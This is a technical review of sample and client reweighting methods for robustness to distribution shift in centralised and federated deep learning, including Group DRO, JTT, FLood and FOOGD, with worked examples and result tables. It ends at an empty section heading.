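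Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. For each weighting, they trained networks from nine random starting points for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). They counted how many test images each network labelled as dogs.

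Early in training, networks trained with more weight on dogs labelled more images as dogs. The effect faded once the networks could classify all the training images correctly, though this took much longer with extreme weights. By the end of training, the weights had no clear relation to the predictions, even on pictures of other objects. On a typical test image, 82% of the weightings agreed on the label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their starting point. The 82% is slightly high relative to the 78% because it uses majority votes over the nine starts, which removes some randomness.

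The same happened with BERT, a language model, when it was trained to recognise paraphrases. Engineers usually train BERT for three or four epochs on a new task, but the most extreme sample weights took more than 100 epochs to lose their effect. Sample weights can therefore still matter in a network that stops training at the usual time.

L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, both preserved part of the effect of sample weights. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Removing images of one class changed the predictions, and giving the remaining images of that class more weight did not reverse the change.

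Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat-and-dog test on a smaller scale, with three random starts. The effect of the weights disappeared after about 230 epochs. L2 regularisation again restored some of it, but only when the classes were the same size. With unequal classes, which are the usual reason for using weights, neither the weights nor L2 regularisation helped. Vo's test of covariate shift is uninformative because all the models scored about 50% on a two-class task.

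### Why the boundary stops moving

The explanation lies in the margin, which measures how far a sample is on the correct side of the model's decision boundary. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, falls roughly as e^(−m) when the margin m is large. Once every training sample is on the correct side, the model can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its parameters, so the margins keep growing. A sample weight v then has less and less influence, because

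v e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln v))

A weight of 256 has the same effect as subtracting 5.5 from the sample's margin, which is a large change if the margin is 6 but negligible if it is 600.

Suppose a classifier has to separate a tumour scan at position 0 on a line from a healthy scan at position 4. It puts its boundary at b, and its parameters have scale s, so the margins are sb and s(4 − b). With a weight of 256 on the tumour scan, the loss is 256 e^(−sb) + e^(−s(4−b)), which is lowest at

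b = 2 + ln 256 / (2s)

At s = 5 the boundary is at 2.55, well towards the healthy scan. At s = 20 it is at 2.14, and at s = 200 it is at 2.01, almost exactly halfway. The halfway point is the maximum-margin solution, the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest samples on both sides. It depends on where the samples are, not on their weights.

In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved that linear classifiers approach this solution under any fixed positive weights if a straight boundary can separate the classes. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. If no straight boundary separates the data, the weights still affect the final classifier. Byrd and Lipton explain the effect of L2 regularisation by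 noting that it stops s from growing, but they have no such explanation for batch normalisation.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, examine the early phase of training. They trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without sample weights, the network learned to separate the large classes by step 40, but separated the small ones from each other only at step 183. With sample weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. They prove that, in a simplified model, suitable sample weights make the network learn large and small classes at the same speed but do not change its final state.

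### A theorem for weights that change

The weights in these experiments were fixed, whereas a shift signal changes as the model learns. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the analysis to changing weights. Their term "generalised reweighting" covers any method that gives sample i a weight q_i(t) at step t and then changes the parameters to lower

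Σ_i q_i(t) ℓ(x_i, y_i; w), with Σ_i q_i(t) = 1

ERM, importance weighting and the sample weights that Ling and colleagues derive from an OOD score all fit this definition. However, the theorem concerns a single model trained on pooled data.

The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss, where every training step adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters. Suppose the parameters start at zero and the model trains on two samples with three features each, (1, 0, 0) with label 2 and (0, 1, 0) with label −1. Training can change only the first two parameters, so the only values it can reach that fit both labels are (2, −1, 0). Giving the first sample ten times the weight makes the first parameter reach 2 sooner, but the final model is the same. Weights also leave the final model unchanged for other samples if training fits all of them and their inputs are linearly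 independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others.

For neural networks, the theorem requires extremely wide, fully connected layers, squared loss, a small learning rate and unlimited training time. Each sample's weight must also settle at a value above zero, so the theorem doesn't cover a rule that eventually gives familiar samples no weight, or one whose weights never settle. Under these conditions, the predictions of a reweighted network and an ERM network with the same starting point become identical as the width grows. For the usual classification loss without regularisation, Zhai and colleagues prove the result only for linear models.

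They also show that weak regularisation makes little difference. If a regularised network with squared loss still reaches a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most a multiple of √ε. To have a larger effect, the penalty must therefore be strong enough to prevent a close fit to the training data. They illustrate this by training a linear model on six images of digits. ERM, importance weighting and Group DRO, which favours the worst-performing group, all reached the same parameters with no penalty or a weak one, but different parameters when the penalty was 100 times stronger than the weak one. An experiment this small cannot show how closely the theorem describes the networks that engineers use.

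### Changing the loss so that weights count

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the problem to the exponential shape of cross-entropy. They replace it with a loss that falls more slowly at large margins, in the simplest case as 1/m. Since v/m = 1/(m/v), a weight of 256 then has the same effect as dividing the margin by 256, which matters as much at large margins as at small ones. In the example with two scans, the best boundary under this loss is at 3.76, whether s is 5, 20 or 200.

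The experiments tested the new loss on networks that fitted all their training data. One task was to tell cats from dogs after training on ten times as many cats as dogs. The other was to recognise blond hair after training on a small sample of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which few of the blond people are men. Both test sets were balanced, so the figures measure accuracy under a known subpopulation shift. The stronger weights are the standard ones raised to a power above 1.

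| Task and weights | Cross-entropy | Slower-falling loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, none | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Hair colour, standard | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| Hair colour, stronger | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| Cats and dogs, none | 60.5% | 56.4% |
| Cats and dogs, standard | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| Cats and dogs, stronger | 57.4% | 63.0% |

Weights raised accuracy with the new loss but not with cross-entropy, as the theory predicts. The practical gain is smaller, because the new loss did worse than cross-entropy when neither used weights. Early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on a validation set is highest, was also a strong alternative. With it, cross-entropy with standard weights reached 84.9% on hair colour, more than any network in the table.

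Wang and colleagues got the highest worst-group accuracy, 72.1%, with a simpler method, which was to discard images until all four combinations of hair colour and sex were equally common. If every group shrinks to the size of the smallest, this leaves about 132 of 3,255 images. A tuned version of the new loss reached 53.3%, and that loss combined with Group DRO reached 66.5%. The 72.1% has a standard error of 8.6 points, so its lead over the combination with Group DRO is uncertain.

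### Group DRO needs regularisation

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Group DRO for deep networks. Group DRO has the same objective as agnostic federated learning, with labelled groups of samples in place of clients. After each small batch, it multiplies a group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's loss, then rescales all the weights to sum to one.

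One test used Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a network can do well on average by looking at the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the full CelebA data, 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new images.

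| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard training, both methods fitted the training data almost perfectly, and on CelebA they did equally badly on the worst group. Group DRO did better on Waterbirds, so the theorem does not fully describe these networks. Their batch normalisation may be part of the reason.

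Regularisation alone made ERM worse on the rare groups, because a network that cannot fit every sample fails to fit those that contribute least to the average loss. Group DRO changes which samples the network fails to fit. The right kind of regularisation depends on the model. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, a stronger L2 penalty did not help, but with early stopping Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%.

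Fixed weights inversely proportional to group size were less reliable. They came within six points of Group DRO on both image tasks, but on MultiNLI they reached 64.8% on the worst group, below ERM's 66.4%. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the network overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

### Using a model's own errors as the shift signal

Group DRO needs a group label for every training sample. Just Train Twice (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) replaces those labels with a shift signal, which is whether a first model misclassifies the sample. JTT trains this first model in the ordinary way for a limited number of epochs, then trains a second model from scratch with each misclassified sample repeated a fixed number of times.

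Each cell in the table lists average accuracy first, then worst-group accuracy. CivilComments is the collection of online comments from the WILDS benchmark. CVaR DRO, another method that doesn't use group labels, trains on the fraction of samples with the highest current loss.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR DRO | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 72.6 | 96.0 / 75.9 | 93.3 / 86.7 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
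| CelebA | 95.6 / 47.2 | 82.5 / 64.4 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.4 / 67.9 | 82.0 / 68.0 | 78.6 / 72.6 | 81.4 / 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 92.6 / 57.4 | 92.5 / 60.5 | 91.1 / 69.3 | 88.9 / 69.9 |

JTT improved worst-group accuracy over ERM by an average of 16.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.2. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 20.7 points and lowered average accuracy by 2.8. Every method in the table raised worst-group accuracy on every dataset but lowered average accuracy. Knowing the groups, as Group DRO requires, gave a larger gain on the worst group and a smaller loss in average accuracy, except on CivilComments, where JTT kept higher average accuracy and nearly matched Group DRO on the worst group.

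The errors identify rare groups only roughly. On Waterbirds, they included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the errors. That was still about 16 times their share of the training set. On MultiNLI, the worst group's share rose only from 1.0% to 2.2%, and the gain in accuracy was also the smallest.

Liu and colleagues then swapped each selected Waterbirds image for a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The benefit therefore came from which groups received more weight and hardly depended on which images within them the first model had found difficult. An OOD score could presumably work the same way if unfamiliar samples come mostly from neglected groups.

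Updating the selection more often lowered worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, it was 77.1% when the errors were reselected every 10 epochs and 88.6% when they were reselected every 50. CVaR DRO, which selects new samples at every step, also did much worse than JTT. On Waterbirds, its selection kept switching between the worst group and the others. Federated methods that recompute an OOD score in every round may have the same problem, although nobody tested such a score in these experiments.

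### Later tests of group reweighting

More recent work confirms that group weights help, but how much they reduce average performance varies. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports fairly consistent gains from Group DRO on most datasets, though smaller than those from two newer correction methods. In one version of an artificial task with squares, Group DRO raised accuracy on the rare groups from almost zero to about 50% but lowered it on the common groups. In another version, accuracy on the common groups stayed high.

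*STaR-DRO* (2026) found a clearer drop in average performance when DRO was used to train a language model to label text. Standard DRO lowered the average loss across groups, but its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 2.11 and 1.35 points below those of ordinary training on the two levels of labels. A more stable way of updating the weights raised both scores by 1.13 points instead. At least in this task, the drop came from how DRO set the weights and was avoidable.

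Another option is to train a network normally and then retrain only its last layer. That layer has too few parameters to fit every training sample, so the sample weights still affect the result. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose these weights, and *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) learns one for each sample. The second method outperformed Group DRO on the worst group while using fewer group labels, and it beat an earlier last-layer method by an average of one point.

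*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) lists an average accuracy on Waterbirds of 84.1% for ERM and 93.5% for Group DRO, so Group DRO appears to improve average accuracy as well as worst-group accuracy. The gain in average accuracy is probably an effect of combining results from different experiments, because the paper's average figures for Group DRO are identical to those in the 2021 JTT paper, where ERM reached 97.3%.

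### When robustness improves and clean accuracy does not

Suppose that sample weights lower accuracy from 95% to 93% on a group that makes up 90% of the training data, and raise it from 60% to 75% on the remaining 10%. Clean accuracy, measured on the training mix, goes from

0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5% to 0.9 × 93 + 0.1 × 75 = 91.2%

If the two groups are equally common in deployment, accuracy rises from 77.5% to 84%. More generally, if the rare group's share of deployment is p, accuracy changes by 15p − 2(1 − p) = 17p − 2 percentage points, so the weights help whenever that share is more than 11.8%.

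A test on clean images would probably miss the drop in accuracy. With 2,000 test images, each clean accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 points, twice the drop. A researcher could truthfully report that the method improved robustness with no significant change in clean accuracy, even though it made the model worse on nine tenths of the training distribution.

This pattern is most likely under subpopulation shift with known groups. JTT trains without group labels but needs some for tuning. When Liu and colleagues chose its settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, below ERM in both cases. On Waterbirds, a validation set of 119 labelled images kept worst-group accuracy at 86.9%, but with half as many it dropped to 76.0%.

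The training procedure must also keep the network from fitting every sample, through early stopping or strong regularisation, or use a loss that preserves the effect of the weights. Without any of these, long training can remove the gain, as it did on CelebA. A federated study should therefore report training accuracy alongside its test results, because sample weights have little effect on a network that already fits every training sample.

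Hospitals could serve as known groups in a federated network, but a rare scanner may supply a few images at each of many hospitals. Every hospital's average loss then looks normal, so a method that weights whole clients can't single out those images. Weighting individual samples could still identify them. These experiments don't directly test whether sample weights help with a scanner that no hospital has used, because every group in their test sets also appears in training.

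## Federated experiments on clients with different class mixes

On pooled data, sample weights have little lasting effect on a deep network that trains until it fits every image. In federated training, they may still help by reducing client drift. If most of a client's images show cats, local training biases its model towards predicting cats, and sample weights could reduce that bias.

In February 2026, Ling and colleagues tested their framework, FLood, which uses an out-of-distribution score to set both sample weights and aggregation weights. The clients in their experiments had different class mixes (label skew).

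### How FLood sets its weights

Each participating client trains on batches of 50 images. For every batch, it goes through four steps.

1. It computes the energy score of each image with its current local model. A high score indicates a familiar image.
2. It sets a threshold at the q-th percentile of the 50 scores and marks the images below it as "pseudo-OOD".
3. It multiplies the loss of each marked image by λ_t, leaves the other losses unchanged, and averages all 50.
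4. It changes the model to lower this average.

The sample weight λ_t depends on the round t:

λ_t = a(1 − cos(πt/T))

The weight grows until round T and then stays at 2a. Ling and colleagues use a = 200 and T = 1,000, so the final weight is 400. They start with a low weight because scores from a barely trained model are unreliable.

Because the threshold is a percentile, every batch contains the same share of marked images, however familiar the batch is. The paper is inconsistent about how large that share is. According to the equation, the default of q = 0.7 marks the lowest-scoring 70%. But the paper's discussion of the results attributes poor accuracy at q = 0.1 to too many marked images, although the equation would then mark only 10%. That explanation makes sense only if q is the share left unmarked, in which case the default marks 30%.

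After local training, the client scores all its images with its new model and sends the average, φ_k, to the server. The aggregation weight is

p_k = Norm(Norm(n_k) + α Norm(φ_k))

where n_k is the client's number of images, α is 0.5, and Norm rescales the values to a comparable range. Suppose Norm divides each value by the total. For the three hospitals with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 images, average scores of 4, 4 and 8 would give the smallest hospital half of the total score. Its weight would be (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 1.5 = 0.23, compared with 0.1 under FedAvg.

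### A convergence bound with a remainder

Ling and colleagues prove that, over R rounds, the average squared size of the gradient of FedAvg's objective F satisfies

(1/R) Σ_t E‖∇F(θ_t)‖² ≤ O(1/√R) + O((ε + δ)²)

where θ_t are the global model's parameters in round t. A gradient of zero means that no small change in the parameters would lower the loss to first order. More rounds shrink the first term but not the second. In the second term, δ limits how far the sample weights can move a client's gradient from its ordinary value, and ε limits how far the combined gradient can be from the gradient of F.

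The bound gives no reason to expect FLood to beat FedAvg. The guarantee is strongest without sample weighting, because δ is then zero. Ling and colleagues expect good scores and moderate weights to keep ε and δ small, but a weight of 400 makes a marked image contribute 400 times as much to the gradient as usual.

The O(1/√R) term also has a large constant, because it includes the square of the largest sample weight. That square is 160,000, and dividing it by the square root of 2,000 rounds still leaves a factor of about 3,600. The proof assumes each client's update is a single step on one batch, but in the experiments a client with 500 images takes 50 steps per round.

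### Accuracy under label skew

The experiments ran for 2,000 rounds, and in each round 10 of the 100 clients made five passes over their data. The table gives test accuracy for ResNet-8, a small image network. Severe and mild skew are Dirichlet splits with parameters of 0.1 and 1.0, and in the "two classes" setting each client holds images from only two classes. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and SVHN is the house-number collection. The fourth column shows the best of nine other federated methods.

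| Data | Class mix | FedAvg | Best other method | FLood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Severe skew | 72.79% | 75.75% (FedDisco) | 84.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mild skew | 90.82% | 91.89% (SCAFFOLD) | 93.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Two classes | 43.53% | 61.21% (FedDecorr) | 62.37% |
| CIFAR-100 | Severe skew | 65.51% | 67.68% (FedMR) | 70.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mild skew | 67.59% | 70.77% (SCAFFOLD) | 71.44% |
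| CIFAR-100 | Two classes | 8.64% | 12.02% (FedDecorr) | 15.31% |
| SVHN | Severe skew | 86.49% | 92.91% (FedMR) | 94.50% |
| SVHN | Mild skew | 94.94% | 95.76% (FedMR) | 95.85% |
| SVHN | Two classes | 80.00% | 87.99% (FedMR) | 86.55% |

FLood beat FedAvg in every setting, by 11.6 points under severe skew on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 under mild skew. FedMR, a method that changes how the server combines models, did better than FLood on SVHN when each client held two, three or five classes. It was much less reliable elsewhere, and its accuracy fell to 36.03% on CIFAR-10 under severe skew. FLood also combined well with some methods that correct local training. With two classes per client on CIFAR-10, adding it to FedDecorr raised accuracy from 61.21% to 69.31%, well above FLood alone. Adding it to SCAFFOLD gave 58.20%, better than SCAFFOLD alone but worse than FLood alone.

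The test images come from the same collections as the pooled training images, so these figures measure clean accuracy. They contradict the unqualified claim that weighting by a shift signal improves robustness but not clean accuracy. Under label skew, FedAvg's clean accuracy can be far below what training on the pooled data would achieve, so any method that reduces drift has room to improve it.

Ling and colleagues describe the gains as better generalisation, and they show that FLood's loss changes less than FedAvg's when they perturb the model's parameters. They did not test the model on corrupted images or a held-out domain, so this is indirect evidence about how it handles unfamiliar inputs.

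The margins of error are also hard to judge, because the published standard deviations describe fluctuations over the last 50 rounds, not differences between repeated runs. Under severe skew on CIFAR-10, FedAvg's standard deviation was 5.95 points, so its accuracy was still varying widely from round to round. FLood's was 1.66, which suggests that part of its advantage is steadier training.

### Most of the gain comes from the sample weights

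Ling and colleagues also ran each half of FLood separately on CIFAR-10 under severe skew, with two kinds of network.

| Network | FedAvg | Client weighting only | Sample weighting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 72.79% | 74.46% | 82.71% | 84.43% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 55.01% | 56.99% | 63.40% | 66.57% |

Sample weighting raised accuracy by 9.9 points on ResNet-8 and client weighting by 1.7, which is well within the fluctuation between rounds.

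The gain may be larger because the energy score picks out classes that are rare at a client. Suppose a batch contains 45 cats and 5 dogs, and the 15 marked images include all the dogs. Giving each marked image a weight of 400 raises the dogs' share of the total weight from 10% to 33%, so local training pulls the model less strongly towards cats. This can't be the whole explanation, because FLood also gained 18.8 points over FedAvg when clients held only two classes each, and weighting samples cannot add images of the eight missing classes.

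The choice of score made little difference under mild skew, where seven scores gave between 93.28% and 93.54%. Under severe skew, the maximum softmax probability reached 84.45% and the energy score 84.43%. But ASH-S, a score that removes a network's weaker internal signals and amplifies the rest, gave 10.00%, the same as guessing, both under severe skew and with two classes per client. It worked normally under milder skew. Ling and colleagues suggest that unstable scores add noise to the weights. The score affects both sample weights and aggregation weights, so the comparison can't show which of them caused the failure.

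### A growing weight also enlarges the training steps

FLood divides the sum of the weighted losses by the number of images, not by the total weight. A larger λ_t therefore increases the whole loss and the size of the training steps, as well as changing the relative importance of the images. This is an inference from the published formulas. It matters because the learning rate, which sets the basic step size, shrinks by 0.2% per round for every method.

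The table shows both quantities, assuming 30% of each batch is marked. The last column is the average weight multiplied by the learning rate. For FedAvg the average weight is always 1, so this product equals the learning rate.

| Round | Weight of a marked image | Average weight in the batch | Learning rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.0100 | 0.007 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0094 | 0.009 |
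| 100 | 9.8 | 3.6 | 0.0082 | 0.030 |
| 500 | 200 | 60.7 | 0.0037 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 120.7 | 0.0014 | 0.16 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 120.7 | 0.0002 | 0.022 |

For the first 31 rounds, FLood gives unfamiliar images less weight than familiar ones, the reverse of its stated purpose. By the end, the product of FLood's learning rate and image weight is more than twice FedAvg's starting learning rate, while FedAvg's rate has fallen to a fiftieth of its starting value. If 70% of each batch is marked as unfamiliar, FLood's product is more than twice as large from round 500 onwards. The actual steps probably grow less, because images the model has already learned contribute small gradients. Even so, FedAvg might have done better with a learning rate that fell more slowly.

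Weight decay, which acts here as L2 regularisation, does not grow with the loss, so its strength relative to the loss falls by a factor of about 120. Strong L2 regularisation helped keep sample weights effective in the centralised experiments, but FLood weakens this regularisation as the sample weights rise.

None of the published ablations separates the effect of which images are chosen from the effect of step size. The version with only sample weighting still has the larger loss, and changing a, T or the shape of the schedule alters both the choice of images and the step size. Some of the results fit either explanation. FLood trailed most other methods early in training and overtook them later, which Ling and colleagues attribute to increasingly reliable scores. But FLood also kept taking large steps after the other methods had almost stopped. Ling and colleagues also blame unreliable early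 scores for the unstable training they saw when T was small. With T = 100, however, the weight would reach 400 while the learning rate was still 0.0082, so large steps could also explain the instability.

The comparison of scores is evidence that the choice of images matters too. All seven scores used the same schedule and therefore had the same average weight, but accuracy with two classes per client ranged from 55.43% to 62.37%, excluding ASH-S, which collapsed. Some of that spread may come from the aggregation weights.

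*A Second Opinion for Every Label* (2026), which weights samples by how trustworthy their labels appear, avoids increasing the step size by dividing every weight by the average over all clients. With 30% of images marked, dividing FLood's final weights this way would give 3.3 for a marked image and 0.008 for any other. In the second half of its run, FLood therefore trains almost entirely on the marked, low-scoring images, much like methods that keep only the samples with the highest loss. Dividing by the average would remove the extra step size, and shuffling the weights as a control would then isolate the effect of the energy score.

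### What a confident client knows

FLood treats a high average score as a sign that a client's update is reliable. However, each client computes this score with the model it has just trained, using the same training images. A model trained only on cat images can become very confident by learning to predict "cat" every time, while a model trained on all ten classes has a harder task and may be less confident. FLood could therefore give more weight to the clients with the most skewed class mixes, which contribute most to drift. The ablation reports only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show which clients received more weight.

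Low training loss is also ambiguous, because a client with only one class can achieve it without learning to distinguish classes. *Federated Learning and Class Imbalances* (2026) measures a client's label quality by the inverse of its average loss on its own data, and *FedSCAM (Federated Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Clustered Aggregation and Modulation)* (2026) describes FedLW, a 2025 method that also derives reliability from training loss. A single-class client can therefore score well on either measure.

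*FedCC* (2026) interprets confidence almost the opposite way. It uses the entropy of a client's predictions to measure how strongly the model favours the classes that client already has, and assigns maximum uncertainty to classes that are rare or missing there. This limits how much a client's bias can affect the labels it assigns to new images. *Breaking the Prototype Bias Loop* (2026) instead has each client report a separate confidence for every class, so a client can strongly influence the shared description of cats but have little influence on that of dogs.

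A client's confidence is more informative on images that it has not trained on. *Who to Trust?* (Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues, 2025) studies clients that share predictions on a public set of unlabelled images instead of their models. Many of these images belong to classes that a given client has never seen, and its predictions for them can be misleading. Each client therefore sends the server a statistical model of its typical outputs, and the server gives less weight to the client's prediction for an image when the output looks atypical. This weighting worked best when clients differed strongly and matched plain averaging when they did not.

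Unequal client weights also reduce the effective sample size. If one of ten clients gets half the weight and the others share the rest equally, the effective number of clients is 3.6. Kovalchuk and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the combined prediction. A smaller effective sample size raises the bound's variance term, so unequal weights lower the bound only if they reduce its bias term by more. The bound applies to averaged predictions, so it does not transfer directly to FLood, which averages parameters.

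### Class mix, server-side loss and typicality as signals

Other methods weight clients without measuring each client's confidence on its own data. *FedDisco* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses each client's mix of classes. In *FedLBW* (Kundroo, Singh and Kim, 2026), the server tests each client's model on a small labelled dataset. *FedOUI* (Fernández-Hernández, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) looks for clients whose models have unusual internal activity. The table compares these methods with FLood's client weighting on CIFAR-10.

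| Method | Clients that gain weight | FedAvg | With client weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLood, client weighting only | Confident on their own images | 72.79% | 74.46% |
| FedDisco | Even mix of classes | 68.47% | 70.05% |
| FedLBW | Low loss on the server's images | 50.97% | 58.63% |
| FedOUI | Typical internal activity | 21.63% | 23.43% |

The rows are not comparable, because the experiments differ in network, training time and number of clients. FedDisco's row also uses a milder Dirichlet split, with a parameter of 0.5 instead of 0.1.

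FedDisco sets each client's weight in proportion to

n_k − a d_k + b

and replaces negative values with zero. Here n_k is the client's share of all the data, a and b are constants, and d_k is the distance between its class proportions and an even mix. Measured as an ordinary straight-line distance over ten classes, d_k is 0 for a perfectly even client, 0.63 for one with two equally common classes and 0.95 for one with a single class. The client sends this number only once. Ye and colleagues arrived at the formula partly through experiments in which they averaged the models of two clients with similar amounts of data. Equal weights were not the best choice, and the average did best when the more accurate model had roughly 70% to 90% of the weight.

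The gain was larger when only some clients took part in each round. In a test with 60 clients, 50 had data biased towards a few classes and 10 had data from every class. With 10 clients taking part per round, FedDisco raised accuracy from 54.27% to 61.59%. A small random group can easily contain too few balanced clients, and giving extra weight to the ones it does contain partly makes up for this.

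In the tests by Ling and colleagues, FedDisco reached 75.75% under severe skew, slightly above FLood's client weighting alone. It gave no improvement with two classes per client, probably because every client was about equally far from an even mix. The comparison may understate FedDisco's benefit because Ling and colleagues set b to 1, and a larger b makes the weights more equal. Ye and colleagues recommend 0.1 and report gains in most cases for values between 0.05 and 0.4.

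A client's class mix doesn't show whether its scanner is unusual or its labels are wrong. FedOUI uses a more general measure of how clients differ. Each client runs 32 of its images through its model and measures how close each unit in one layer comes to being on for half of them and off for the other half. The server then gives less weight to clients whose result is far from the middle of that round's range. In three runs on a reduced training set of 3,000 images, average accuracy rose by 1.8 points with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so the experiment does not establish a benefit. With noisy clients, final accuracy was lower than FedAvg's.

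Favouring typical clients is also risky under label skew. *FedReason* (2026) points out that robust aggregation rules rely on honest updates being similar, so they can discard useful updates when clients have different classes.

FedLBW had the largest gain in the table, 7.7 points. The server holds 1,000 labelled images, 100 from each CIFAR-10 class, and weights each client in inverse proportion to its model's loss on them. Losses of 1, 2 and 4 give weights of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. A model that has learned only to answer "cat" does badly on these images, however confident it is. Unlike FLood and FedDisco, FedLBW needs suitable labelled data on the server. Its advantage over FedAvg shrank to 1.5 points under a milder split, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.6.

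Kundroo and colleagues then replaced the server's images with house numbers from SVHN, whose ten labels are unrelated to CIFAR-10's. At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3, accuracy was 70.03%, compared with 72.20% for the matching images and 67.60% for FedAvg. About half of the gain over FedAvg remained when the test images had almost no connection with the task. They present this as robustness to a poorly matched dataset, and the ranking of clients still partly agreed with the original one.

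FedLBW's improvement may come simply from ignoring how much data each client has. If all clients have similar losses on SVHN, their weights are nearly equal, and the method no longer favours large clients. In these experiments, clients held between 14 and 1,409 images under the most severe skew. *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2025) found that equal weights gave a lower loss than weighted FedAvg when some clients took part more often than others, but in the FedLBW experiments the server chose clients at random. FLood's formula also moves towards equal weights when clients have similar scores. Neither method's experiments include a comparison with equal client weights, which would show how much of the gain comes from the signal itself.

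## Federated experiments that report clean and shifted accuracy together

Ling and colleagues measured only FLood's clean accuracy, so their experiments cannot show whether a shift signal also helps on unfamiliar images. A few federated studies test each model on both ordinary images and corrupted copies. If a method raises both accuracies by the same amount, it has probably just produced a better classifier. A larger gain on the corrupted copies is evidence of extra robustness.

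### FOSTER and SCONE

Two methods from 2023 each addressed part of the problem. FOSTER is a federated detection method. Most clients lack some classes that other clients have, so it trains a generator to produce artificial examples of the missing classes, and each client learns to treat them as unfamiliar. SCONE handles both corrupted images and unknown classes, but on pooled data. It learns from an unlabelled mixture of the inputs a deployed model might receive. Liao and colleagues argue that SCONE does not suit federated learning because it needs examples of outliers and an energy margin that works for every client.

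Their own method, FOOGD (2024), aims to do both jobs without outlier examples.

### How FOOGD works

FOOGD trains two networks at each client, an ordinary classifier and a small "score model". The score is the gradient of the log density, s(z) = ∇ log p(z), which points towards regions where data is more common. The variable z is an image's features, the numbers the classifier computes just before its final layer. Each round has four steps.

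1. The client computes the features of its images and of altered copies. The alteration, Fourier augmentation, mostly changes colour and texture and keeps shapes.
2. It fits the score model to the features of the original images.
3. It trains the classifier on the original images, with a penalty if the features of the altered copies do not fit the density that the score model describes.
4. The server averages both networks with FedAvg's usual weights, n_k / n.

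After training, FOOGD flags an input as belonging to an unknown class if the norm (length) of its score is large. For a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, s(z) = −z, so the norm is 0.5 at z = 0.5 and 4 at z = 4, which is far from most of the data.

The density p is unknown, so the client learns the score indirectly. It adds random noise σv to the features and trains the score model to output −v/σ, which points back towards the original features. A second term in the loss compares real features with artificial ones that the score model generates.

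The penalty in step 3 is a Stein discrepancy. It relies on the fact that if z follows the density p, then for any suitable test function φ

E[φ(z) s(z) + φ′(z)] = 0

For the bell curve and φ(z) = z, the expression inside the brackets is 1 − z², which averages 0 because the variance is 1. If augmentation stretched the features to a variance of 4, the average would be −3. FOOGD takes the largest mismatch over a family of test functions and adds 0.05 times the resulting discrepancy to the classification loss.

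FOOGD regularises features and does not reweight samples. Every training image keeps a weight of 1, and a client's aggregation weight does not depend on how unusual its data looks.

The theory behind the averaging step has a gap, because averaging the clients' scores doesn't always give the score of their combined data. If one client's features follow a bell curve centred on −4 and another's follow one centred on 4, their scores are −(z + 4) and −(z − 4), which average to −z. That is the score of a bell curve centred on 0, where neither client has much data, and a detector using it would mark both clients' images as unfamiliar. Liao and colleagues treat the global score model as this kind of average in their error bound. FOOGD still detected unknown classes well under severe label skew, perhaps because repeated averaging keeps the clients' features similar.

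### How much of the gain is clean accuracy

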